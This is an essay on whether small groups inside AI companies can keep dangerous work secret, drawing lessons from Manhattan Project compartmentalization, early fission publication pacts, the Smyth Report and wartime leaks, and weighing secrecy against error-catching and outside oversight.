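# Can a small AI group keep dangerous work secret? Evidence from compartmentalized weapons programs

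## How secret weapons programs worked and what AI companies keep secret

Compartmentalization is the practice of dividing a project so that each person learns only what their job requires. Governments used it in the twentieth century to build weapons without telling their enemies, their citizens or most of their workers. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models, now have a similar problem. A model that could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid should not be published freely, and the same may be true of the methods behind it. A company can limit such work to a few people. Can a group that small keep the secret, and what problems does the secrecy cause?

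Publishing a discovery gives it to everyone, including people who would misuse it, but it also lets outsiders look for mistakes. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. It withdrew three of them for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is a small share, and OpenAI might have found the errors later anyway. Still, it had not found them before posting, and outsiders could not have checked the manuscripts if the company had kept them secret.

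An unchecked error is more worrying in a claim that a powerful AI system is safe than in a mathematics paper, where it harms nobody. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, discusses this risk in its essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. The essay defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and predicts that only a few dozen people would have the job of working out whether such a system was trustworthy. It guesses, with low confidence, that opening the safety arguments and the models to outside researchers would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. The essay replaces an earlier view that openness would set off a race, which whoever cut the most corners would win. It now holds that the race is happening anyway, so secrecy helps less than it seems to.

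### Clearance, need to know and compartments

A secret program normally controls access in two steps. A person first receives clearance after someone investigates their background and judges that they can keep a secret. The need-to-know rule then limits them to documents their current work requires, regardless of their rank or reputation for honesty. Anyone with authorized access to any part of the secret is an insider, even if that part is a single valve.

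The Manhattan Project, the wartime American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, had written regulations that allowed each person only the information their job required, according to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a government history by the National Counterintelligence Center. The regulations also divided employees into small teams and barred each team from inspecting or discussing the others' work.

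Many of the people who helped build, supply and run one of the Manhattan Project's bomb-fuel factories knew too little about it to tell a spy much. Project staff broke up the blueprints so that nobody handling a few sheets could tell what the building was for. Firms that received equipment orders could not make an item and assemble it in the same place. When the plant was ready to start, its managers split the orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that none could easily guess their use. The operators watched indicators and turned dials. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *The Manhattan Project* that they did not know they were aiming streams of uranium ions, let alone making fuel for a new weapon.

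The rule could get a bit absurd. *Little boxes of doom* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints a story from 1946 about a courier who drove a small box several hundred miles without knowing what was in it. His orders were to abandon the car and run if the box did anything unusual. This kept the secret from him, but it also left him no way to judge how much danger he was in.

Compartments limit the damage from both leaks and espionage because people can give away only what they know. A leak is any disclosure of secret information, careless or deliberate, to someone not authorized to have it, as when an engineer talks too freely at dinner. Espionage is the deliberate collection of secrets for a rival state or company, as when a foreign intelligence service recruits that engineer.

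### The Manhattan Project in outline

Chemists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In fission, a neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases energy and more neutrons that can split other atoms in a chain reaction. For about three years, the American government paid for only small-scale research. The Army formally set up its Manhattan District on June 18, 1942, and put Leslie Groves in charge on September 17, according to the National Park Service. The first test explosion was on July 16, 1945. The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki three days later.

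Estimates of the Manhattan Project's cost differ mostly because they use different end dates. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) gives $1.83 billion through August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* gives $2.2 billion "by the end of the war", but the project's monthly accounts reach that total only at the end of 1946.

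Far more people worked on the Manhattan Project than its peak workforce suggests. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used the project's own personnel report to find that employment peaked at 125,310 in mid-1944. That number covers contractors' staff but leaves out several thousand soldiers, and it doesn't account for turnover. At Hanford, one of the main sites, about a fifth of the construction workers left every month. Allowing for turnover, Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, roughly one American in 250.

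Most of them were there because of the fuel. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a uranium bomb needs, and separating it from the rest took enormous plants. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did this work and used about 60% of the project's money, by Ord's breakdown. Hanford, in Washington State, used another 20% and made plutonium, the other fuel, in three large reactors. The science behind those reactors came largely from the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, where a team under Enrico Fermi achieved the first controlled chain reaction on December 2, 1942. Los Alamos, an isolated laboratory in New Mexico, designed the bombs. It accounted for 4% of the cost and had a little over 2,500 people at the end of the war.

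Groves, an Army engineer, commanded the whole project. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). He called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and believed it also made people more efficient by keeping them on their own tasks. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist, directed Los Alamos and answered to Groves.

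Oppenheimer's clearance shows how much the system left to Groves's judgment. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer concluded that Oppenheimer might still have links to the Communist Party. Groves ordered the clearance anyway a few weeks later, because he considered Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project". He weighed the risk of a leak against the loss of time and decided that losing time was worse.

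### A small group inside a large organization

The Manhattan Project is relevant to small groups despite its half a million workers, because very few of them knew what they were building. Phelan (2015), in *What Was the Manhattan Project?*, quotes a 1945 Life magazine article estimating that "no more than a few dozen" people knew the project's full meaning and that perhaps a thousand were aware that the work involved atoms.

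Life's figures are a press estimate, and they look low. The senior scientists at Los Alamos wore white badges, attended Oppenheimer's lectures and generally knew that the goal was a bomb. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes Groves as the only person who knew about the entire project. The count depends on how much someone has to know to be considered informed. In what follows, a small group means up to a few dozen people who know a whole project, whatever the size of the organization around them.

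A small organization does not necessarily keep its work secret. By Ord's account, the Soviet nuclear program had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. Yet when the physicist Anatoli Alexandrov first visited its Moscow laboratory and got lost, a local child directed him to the place "where they're making the atomic bomb". This is only an anecdote, and Ord suggests that the Soviets were less careful because they were behind and had less to lose from spies.

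An AI company with a secret project would look more like the American case. The AI Futures Project expects that only a few teams in a closed-off part of the company, plus its leaders and security staff, would know about the newest systems, while everyone else kept working around them. But the Manhattan Project needed its large workforce for construction and factory work, and the science cost only about 8% of the total. An AI company that can hand much of its research to AI systems needs to let fewer people in on the secret, and the same essay makes this point about AGI. Ord warns against treating the bomb's history as a guide to later technologies, since no world war is forcing the pace and companies may matter more than governments.

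### What an AI company can hide

The word "secrecy" covers several things that a company could hide or disclose separately.

- Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Rival states and criminals would want them, because whoever copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it.
- Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make models cheaper to train or more capable. Competitors would want these most, since a good method can improve every model they train afterwards.
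- Capability levels are what the company's best model can actually do. Governments and the public would want to know in order to prepare, and competitors in order to see how far behind they are.
- Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, often before release or without any release. Regulators and safety researchers would want to know what the model is doing there and who is watching it.
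- Incidents are the occasions when a model, or the people running it, caused harm or came close. Customers and victims would want to hear of them, and so would other developers who might be about to make the same mistake.

Some of what AI companies keep secret is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that people learn by working beside others and find hard to write down, such as a sense of why a training run is going wrong. A competitor can get this knowledge by hiring someone who has it, but not by copying files from a server.

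Outsiders know least about how AI companies use their own models internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, argues that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be released. A model that speeds up AI research may be worth more to its owner as a private advantage than as a product. The report considers it plausible that companies run such systems with little scrutiny and incomplete safeguards, but acknowledges that there is no public evidence either way. Its proposals include tiered access based on what each employee's work requires, a version of need to know.

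Capability levels can stay hidden for months. The AI Futures Project guesses that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before it is announced. Even after an announcement, outsiders may be unable to test the system. Readers could check the proofs in OpenAI's mathematics papers, for example, but could not test the model that wrote them. The model was closed, and researchers objected to that, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

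A thief can use stolen weights or a stolen training method immediately. Learning that a model has reached some level, or that an incident took place, mostly helps an outsider judge the company. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to publish capabilities and safety arguments but keep the weights secret. But rivals also learn from this news that the capability is possible. Ord counts the feasibility of the atomic bomb among the most important secrets of the war, and the Soviet Union expanded its program immediately after Hiroshima. The AI Futures Project replies that foreign rivals will probably learn of the capability through spying anyway. That reply needs evidence about how well companies can keep secrets.

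### Four tests for a secrecy arrangement

The same four questions apply to any such arrangement, in a weapons program or an AI company: whether the secret holds, whether people catch errors, whether insiders can object, and whether outsiders can hold the group to account.

Whether a secret holds depends on who is trying to learn it. The Manhattan Project's security officers found no sign of German or Japanese espionage against it, and most of Congress never learned what it was voting to fund, but Soviet spies got inside Los Alamos.

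Catching errors is harder to measure because mistakes that nobody notices go unrecorded. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the bomb could have come eighteen months sooner. By his account, the project was slow to see that it could produce enough uranium-235 because the relevant facts were held in different compartments. This is one unhappy participant's estimate, and it can't be tested. James Franck, a physicist who accepted that the Army had to be strict, still said that secrecy had exacted a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time, though Groves thought the opposite.

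Insiders who have objections need someone to raise them with. When Szilard tried to question policy on the bomb, the military chain of command obstructed him, as Wellerstein recounts, while Oppenheimer discouraged discussion at Los Alamos of whether to use the weapon. A closed group can also silence itself through groupthink, a cohesive group's habit of suppressing doubts to preserve agreement. People who can discuss their work only with one another are badly placed to notice this habit.

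Outsiders had very little control over the Manhattan Project. By early 1944 it needed so much money that its leaders could no longer avoid Congress altogether, and they briefed seven senior members that year. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the seven promised their support and helped keep the project secret from other members. They could have refused the money, but they had no independent way to check what the generals and scientists told them.

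A cleared reviewer is an outsider whom the group lets in on the secret to check its work, and who is bound not to disclose it. The reviewer may catch errors and can give other outsiders some assurance, but could also leak the secret. The AI Futures Project expects a government overseeing a secret AGI project to bring in few outside experts because of this risk. A company that admits no reviewers avoids the risk but relies on its own few dozen people to notice their mistakes.

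## Deciding what to hide, from whom and for how long

A group has to know what it is hiding before it can decide whom to let in. The atomic bomb involved at least five kinds of secrets, which stopped being secret at different times.

### Five kinds of secret

The existence of a project is hard to hide for long, because buildings, hiring and spending leave traces. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints a Cleveland Press article from March 1944, almost seventeen months before Hiroshima. A columnist on vacation in New Mexico had picked up gossip about a guarded town called Los Alamos. He put its population at 5,000 to 6,000, named Oppenheimer as the man in charge and mentioned reports of tremendous explosions. But he didn't know what the town was for, and the story that interested him most was that Oppenheimer was building a beam to stop the engines of German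 planes.

Whether something can be done is a separate secret, and it lasts only until the first public demonstration. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, says the biggest secret of the Manhattan Project was that the bomb was possible. The bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945 revealed it to everyone.

A method, meaning how to do the work, stays secret until a rival steals it or works it out. Vannevar Bush, who ran much of America's wartime science, told President Truman in September 1945 that the secret lay mostly in how to build the bombs and run the factories that made them. Many scientists thought other countries might need only about five years to build a bomb. The Soviet Union, with help from its spies, took four.

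Nobody could give away a finished bomb in conversation, as they could the methods for making one. Someone who knew every method would still have to mine the ore and build the plants. For this reason, some American officials argued after the war that controlling the world's uranium mattered more than controlling information about it.

A group can also keep its own conduct secret, including its mistakes. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over American nuclear work after the war, could label information "Restricted" to keep it from foreign powers. According to Physics World, the commission covertly extended the label to information that might damage its own position, including experiments in which American scientists injected patients with plutonium without their knowledge or consent. This kind of secret has no natural end because foreign scientists cannot uncover it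 through their own research. The people it protects often decide how long to keep it.

### The physicists who tried to stop publishing

In early 1939 nobody knew whether a bomb was possible, and a few physicists, led by Leo Szilard, tried to keep Germany from finding out first. Szilard was an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York who had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he had proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to one another. The leading British physicists were not interested, and the mechanism he had in mind for a chain reaction would not have worked. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace), Wellerstein says people could fairly have taken the Szilard of those years for "kind of a crank".

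The discovery of fission made the idea much more plausible, but it still depended on whether a splitting uranium atom released enough neutrons to split others. Szilard took his worries to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" (Weart, *Scientists with a secret*). Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming it would happen and taking precautions. According to Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, Fermi took another two years to believe that anyone could build a bomb.

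On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group he correctly suspected of doing the same experiments. He said that it might become necessary to stop publishing, and that he would cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Fermi also wrote to Joliot that week, about other things, and didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable. The French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published the news that fission releases neutrons.

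The Columbia group had just found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy on principle but said he would go along with the majority, and he asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. When he saw the French paper, he concluded there was nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed, because the French had not yet said how many neutrons each fission released, and a chain reaction depended on that number.

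Szilard and his friends produced a more careful plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would get copies of the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr thought it would be nearly impossible to keep important results from military experts, but agreed to try. A rival group in Washington and the editor of *Physical Review* also joined.

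Joliot refused to join a pact to withhold publication, partly because he believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement which, as far as they could tell, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If someone else published first, Joliot's team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected privately circulated papers to reach Germany anyway.

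A mistaken American news release made things worse. It described the French result as a confirmation of work in Washington, though the physicists there had seen a different and harmless effect. It looked to the French as if the important facts were already coming out in America. They called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late, and a second cable gave Joliot's decision to publish. Smyth (1945), in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, blamed the refusal on a letter in *Physical Review* instead. Weart's account is probably better because he had the cables.

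The other groups' agreement to withhold their results failed because the French refused to join it. On April 22 the French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but their estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. One British physicist warned his government, three scientists in Germany wrote to the authorities in two separate letters, and official research followed in both countries.

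### What the second attempt kept from Germany

The war did more to keep fission research secret than Szilard's letters had. From September 1939 scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard asked the American government's uranium committee to act. He suggested paying younger physicists who gave up publishing, since they had no reputations yet and would be sacrificing more. An admiral replied that the physicists were free to censor themselves.

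For a while the physicists withheld papers one at a time. Szilard held back his own calculations showing that a reactor would probably work, and he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis already in proof. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, now called plutonium. Turner didn't realize that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard talked him into delaying publication.

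This system depended on Szilard hearing about each paper in time. In June, *Physical Review* published a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of Turner's process but had not realized how it related to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had by then found a better way to keep fission research out of print. He arranged to head a subcommittee of the National Research Council and asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission before they printed it. His committee cleared the harmless ones for publication and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. He promised the authors that their papers would eventually be published, with the original date and an acknowledgment of their public spirit. Within a few weeks he controlled all American publication on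 fission, without any help from the government.

Breit's promise about credit was much like Szilard's the year before, but Breit needed only a few editors at home to agree, and he had an official body behind him. He was also asking while German troops were pursuing the remains of the French army. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

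By then Germany had most of the basic science. Physicists had published the discovery of fission, the release of neutrons and their approximate number, and the fact that uranium-235 was the isotope that mattered. The Germans could also work things out for themselves. According to Weart, between June 1939 and February 1940 scientists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all reached, but did not publish, the conclusion that a reactor would run if they could find a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them.

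The most valuable result the Americans withheld was probably Fermi and Anderson's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good moderator. When Szilard proposed keeping the figure secret, Fermi, by Szilard's account, "really lost his temper". But Fermi kept it quiet after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, asked him to. German scientists later made their own measurement, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never had enough of it.

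Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. That seems about as strong as the claim should be. Secrecy helped the Americans only because the Germans had measured carbon incorrectly and the American paper would have corrected their mistake.

### Why Groves published the Smyth Report

Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published a technical history of the Manhattan Project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, the chairman of Princeton's physics department. The Smyth Report, as it became known, had sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946. Even physicists who had worked on the bomb learned from it what colleagues in other compartments had been doing.

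According to Wellerstein (2017) in *The Smyth Report*, Groves supported the release, despite his strong belief in compartments, because he wanted to limit leaks. About half a million people had worked on the project, and after Hiroshima they would all want to talk about it. If nobody told them where the limits were, the secrets would come out in thousands of small leaks. Groves therefore let people discuss their work if it appeared in the report. If it didn't, they should assume that it was still secret and that talking about it would break the Espionage Act. Bush and the chemist James Conant, who had proposed the report in 1944, supported it because they thought citizens needed some basic facts to make sensible decisions about atomic energy.

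The editors allowed information into the book only if it was already known, fairly obvious, or of "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". Smyth recalled in a piece published by the International Atomic Energy Agency that Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised Groves, checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph. As a result, the book contained a lot about physics, which was easier to release, and much less about the chemistry and engineering that made the bomb work. The British still disliked the idea of releasing it and gave way only under pressure. Truman made the final decision.

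Soviet engineers found the Smyth Report, the official American account of the atomic bomb project, very useful. The historian Michael Gordin describes how they used it as a general guide to separating isotopes and as a checklist of problems to solve. It also served as a textbook for the thousands of engineers and workers who were new to the subject. Groves had considered one sentence, about by-products that can choke a reactor, to be a borderline secret. It appeared in the original report, but somebody removed it from the Princeton University Press edition. The Russian translators worked mainly from that edition, yet their version includes the missing sentence word for word. It looks as if someone compared the two texts, in which case the deletion would have shown the Soviets what the Americans wished they had kept secret.

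Groves and his critics disagreed about what would help a rival. Groves was protecting the most advanced technical details, while his critics thought the outline of the program would save the Soviets time. Gordin concludes that in the late 1940s the critics were more right than wrong. Neither side knew how much information Soviet spies had already supplied, and that information made the outline more useful than it would have been alone.

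I think the dispute arises from treating the possibility of a bomb as a single secret that ended at Hiroshima. There were several ways to separate uranium, and a country starting from scratch didn't know which would work on an industrial scale, so the feasibility of each was a separate secret. Groves withheld most details of how they worked, but a reader of the report could still see which were worth the money.

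### Enemies, allies and Americans

The Manhattan Project was hiding from at least three audiences, and did not do equally well against them.

The secrecy held against Germany and Japan, but this is weaker evidence of good American security than it seems. American newspapers broke the voluntary censorship rules on the bomb every couple of weeks, Wellerstein said in an interview on the radio station WQXR. The president of the University of California once gave a speech about a big secret laboratory working on a death ray. Groves was so angry about an article published in Cleveland that he considered having its author drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he found out that the man was in his sixties. As far as Wellerstein can tell, the Axis did nothing with any of these leaks. Its intelligence in America was poor, and the true rumors were mixed with many silly ones.

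Groves wanted to keep as much as possible from "all other nations", including allies. Wellerstein thinks this included Britain, which had sent its own nuclear scientists to help. It certainly included the Soviet Union. When Truman told Stalin at Potsdam that the United States had a terrible new weapon, Stalin seemed unimpressed, probably because his spies had already told him.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked best against the Americans who were paying for the project. Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1% of its employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working on an atomic weapon. Some people in Washington heard rumors, and History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* quotes his view that the Army's atomic work was something of an "open secret" there. But rumors are not much use for oversight, and Truman learned about the project only when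 he became president. The secrecy was partly meant to stop politicians from cutting the project's funding, which is why Congress heard so little.

An AI company could easily end up with the same pattern, where secrecy fails to stop the foreign intelligence services it was meant for but keeps information from board members and regulators who should have it. A skilled intelligence service will try hard to learn a secret and may succeed, but a board member or regulator who gets no answer will usually go without one.

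### How long secrecy stays useful

Wellerstein told Grace that even the military planners expected most of the wartime secrecy to end shortly after the war. Instead, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted all data on making atomic weapons or nuclear fuel, no matter who produced it. Even an idea that a physicist worked out alone from public sources could be secret as soon as the physicist thought of it.

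The problem Wellerstein described to D'Agostino (2021) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* explains why nobody reversed this. Suppose an official has to decide whether to release one small technical fact. The benefit is modest, perhaps some better work in solid-state physics, and the worst case is that it helps a terrorist. Release can't be undone, and the government can always publish later, so the official waits. That is reasonable for each fact, but after decades of such decisions a country has an enormous store of mostly unimportant secrets and a public that thinks nuclear policy is none of its business.

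"The Weapon of Openness" (Kantrowitz, 1989) argues that secrecy also damages the organizations that practice it. Arthur Kantrowitz was an engineering professor at Dartmouth who had run a large research laboratory. His claim concerns only the development of military technology in a long peacetime rivalry, and he did not object to navies hiding their submarines. He also admitted that researchers start out biased towards openness because they are rewarded for publishing.

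Karl Popper held that science advances by trying things and eliminating errors. A new idea has trouble getting a hearing in any hierarchy, so its inventor usually has to win support outside it first, which is much harder in a secret project.

Errors are a bigger problem, and Kantrowitz divided them into two types. People can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing anyone powerful. A cherished error is one that powerful people want to keep for the sake of their prestige, politics or money. If the head of a laboratory has promised the government that a safety test works, a junior researcher who finds a flaw in the test has found a cherished error. In open science, the two sides would argue in journals and meetings, where outsiders can judge the evidence. In a secret project, the dispute becomes political, and the stronger side tends to win, even if both sides argue in technical terms.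 This matters most for big advances, since small steps involve few surprises.

The last part of the argument is that secrecy works less well as an organization ages. People gradually notice colleagues using secrecy to hide failures or win promotion without being punished. More of them start doing it, and the rules get harder to enforce. Because this takes a while to spread, a new organization, set up in an emergency by people with good habits, can use secrecy well for a short time. Kantrowitz thought that this was how the Americans avoided these problems in the Second World War, and that a mature secrecy system would have produced quite different results.

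Kantrowitz's best evidence comes from cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), had objected to open academic research on codes because he feared that a handful of mathematicians with no access to secrets would show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz pointed out that if a small open group could find things that another country's best secret efforts would miss, it might also find things that the NSA had missed. He proposed that governments fund open research alongside their secret programs and keep the two separate.

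Kantrowitz's essay is short, with few examples and fewer sources, and its weakest claim is that secret organizations get worse over time. The NSA and the big defense contractors have done secret work for many decades, and it isn't obvious that they were worse at it in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The British agency GCHQ invented public-key cryptography years before academics did. To prove his claim, Kantrowitz would have to separate the effect of long secrecy from changes in budgets, staff and the difficulty of the work, and he didn't try. Secret organizations are good at hiding their waste, so outsiders probably see too little of it to rule out the decline, but that isn't evidence that it happens.

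A company could sensibly keep a secret for as long as it is worth having if the burden of secrecy stays about the same each year. But if that burden keeps growing, every secrecy arrangement needs an end date, including the ones that seem to be working.

Kantrowitz was worried about work that faces neither public scrutiny nor a market, so ordinary companies are only an apparent counterexample. They routinely develop products in secret without obviously deteriorating, but those products eventually go on sale, and customers find the faults. An AI model that a company uses only internally fits Kantrowitz's description fairly well.

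The idea of cherished errors seems to me much stronger, because it doesn't depend on an institution decaying slowly. The Atomic Energy Commission was hiding embarrassing information almost as soon as it was created, because the power to classify information and a reason to use it were enough.

### What AI rivals can find out for themselves

The existence of a very large AI project is hard to hide at present. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which probably makes such projects visible to foreign governments, though they add that this could change. A small team testing a dangerous capability on a model the company already has would be much easier to hide.

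Rivals can find out that something is possible, and how to do it, without stealing anything. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company described the training only in general terms and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on mathematics and programming tests, and published the weights and an account of the method. This is one case, and some of it may have been copying, since OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Still, hiding the details did not protect OpenAI's lead for long once rivals knew that the approach worked.

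No good general figure exists for this delay. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher listed about 400 research questions, including how long a developer would take to reach a given level of capability from different starting points. A company planning to keep a method secret should probably expect the secret to last months, and should ask what it will do with that time. Four months might be enough to fix a vulnerability or warn a government, but not to justify a plan that only works if nobody else ever has the idea. Keeping the carbon figure secret stayed useful for longer, but the Americans couldn't have known in advance that the Germans would get their own measurement wrong.

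Model weights are different, because a rival can't rediscover them. Another company may pay to train a model that is just as good, but its weights will be different. To get the original weights, someone has to steal them or receive them from an insider. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that written information is rarely enough to produce a technology, since people also need skills, materials and factories. His exception was a computer virus, where the written code is the finished technology. Weights are close to that, which makes them unlike the secrets of the bomb. A thief still needs chips to run them, but doesn't have to build an industrial site like Oak Ridge.

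A model's weights may remain dangerous even as competitors catch up and the weights' commercial value fades. If a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, it can still do so after three other companies have built equally capable models and kept them secure. The weights may therefore need protection long after the method behind them has become common knowledge, so it makes little sense to give both the same label and expiry date.

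That leaves information about the company's conduct, such as its incidents, failed safety tests and what it has told its board. Rivals would gain little from most of this, and they can't work it out for themselves. The company could remove any technical detail that would help an attacker and show the rest to people outside the group. If it gives everything the same classification, it will restrict incident reports as tightly as the model weights, which do need that protection.

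Governments have long had a rule against this. President Reagan's 1982 order on classified information, which Kantrowitz quotes, forbade officials to classify anything to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. Kantrowitz objected that this amounted to telling criminals not to conceal their crimes. A company could easily adopt the same rule, but it would also need someone outside the group with permission to examine what the group has hidden.

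## Finding the ways a secret gets out

From September 1943, Manhattan Project agents investigated more than 1,500 leaks, cases in which classified information reached someone not authorized to have it. They also acted on more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material. Over the life of the project, they investigated about 100 suspected cases of espionage. These figures come from the Manhattan District History, the project's own account, which the government finished declassifying in 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* summarizes them.

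If the count stops at the end of the war, it averages about two investigations a day. Most of the leaks seem to have been inadvertent, and some turned out to be harmless. The count also leaves out leaks that nobody noticed, which is a serious gap for espionage because the project's agents failed to identify the spies who did the most damage.

### Careless talk

In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached that the power of God was greater than the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235. Agents traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless. The basic facts about uranium-235 were already in print, so the college didn't need a source inside the project.

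The agents followed up even silly cases because a careless remark might be a sign of something worse. In most cases they found only carelessness or ignorance, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. An employee who had talked too much usually got a reprimand, a reminder about the Espionage Act and a warning not to do it again. The official history credited people's silence mostly to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, and much less to the threat of punishment.

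An AI company can't count on wartime patriotism, and its employees often have friends at rival companies who would find their work fascinating, so it should expect plenty of careless talk. If it has no recorded leaks, it has probably stopped looking for them, or it punishes people so harshly that nobody admits to one.

Someone with authorized access to a file can easily pass it on. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week somebody had posted them on the internet, where anyone could download them, and Meta had no way to take them back.

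### Newspapers and radio

On June 28, 1943, Byron Price, director of the Office of Censorship, which ran the voluntary press censorship, asked editors not to mention atom smashing, atomic energy, atomic fission or anything equivalent, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Any editor who read the request could work out which subject had become sensitive. At Hanford, the officer in charge made his own deal with the local papers. They kept quiet, and he promised them the story when it broke.

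The Cleveland Press article about Los Alamos shows how little a reporter needed. The laboratory's head of security concluded that nobody could have prevented the leak. He thought the columnist, John Raper, had picked up gossip in Santa Fe and Albuquerque and then looked up Oppenheimer in *Who's Who*. Thousands of local construction workers had been inside the site, and the laboratory's staff shopped in town.

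Wellerstein considers this the worst press leak of the project, because a spy would have learned from its accurate details that the site was worth investigating. One clue he lists is a rumor that no mechanic at Los Alamos could finish a piece of work before handing it to someone else. The rumor exaggerated how compartmentalized the project was, but such elaborate precautions still suggested that the work was important.

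Groves could at least stop the story from spreading. The Office of Censorship blocked a follow-up that *Time* magazine had planned, and no other paper picked up Raper's article. An AI company has no such office to call, so once one journalist publishes the name of a secret project, others will start phoning its employees.

Even perfect discipline inside the project would not have prevented the broadcast that worried Groves most. A network radio program discussed the possibility of an atomic explosion, using information from a scientist who had no connection with the project but some idea of what was going on. The announcer was traveling and read the script from a small station that apparently hadn't checked it against the censorship rules. Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* reprints the story from Groves's memoir.

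Other press leaks are deliberate, and some come from employees who have a serious concern and nobody inside the company to take it to.

### What outsiders can infer

In 1945 two military intelligence officers summoned Abe Krash, the editor of the University of Chicago's student newspaper, after he printed a profile of Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. The officers told him that the article might alert enemy agents to military research on campus. Krash later called this "kind of preposterous", because anyone could see the physicists Fermi and Szilard having lunch in the university dining hall, and their presence already suggested such research.

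The best-known inference of the war came from a lack of journal articles. Georgy Flerov was a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit by anything. Early in 1942, as a Soviet air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, he went to the university library there to see how foreign physicists had responded to his discovery. He found no response and almost nothing else on fission in the American and British journals. The leading people in the field seemed to have stopped publishing on it. Flerov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

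Gregory Breit censored American fission papers to keep results from the Germans, and this helped create the gap in the journals that gave Flerov his clue. Flerov's letter probably mattered less than the legend suggests, because Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on bomb research there in 1941. He had also learned only that a project probably existed, not how to build anything.

An AI company can also give away secret work if a productive researcher stops publishing, or if a team that never needed biologists suddenly hires four. It can make the lack of papers less revealing by withholding papers across a wider area, but that also hides a lot of harmless work. It could also let people in the secret group keep publishing on other subjects, which hides less harmless work but takes up their time.

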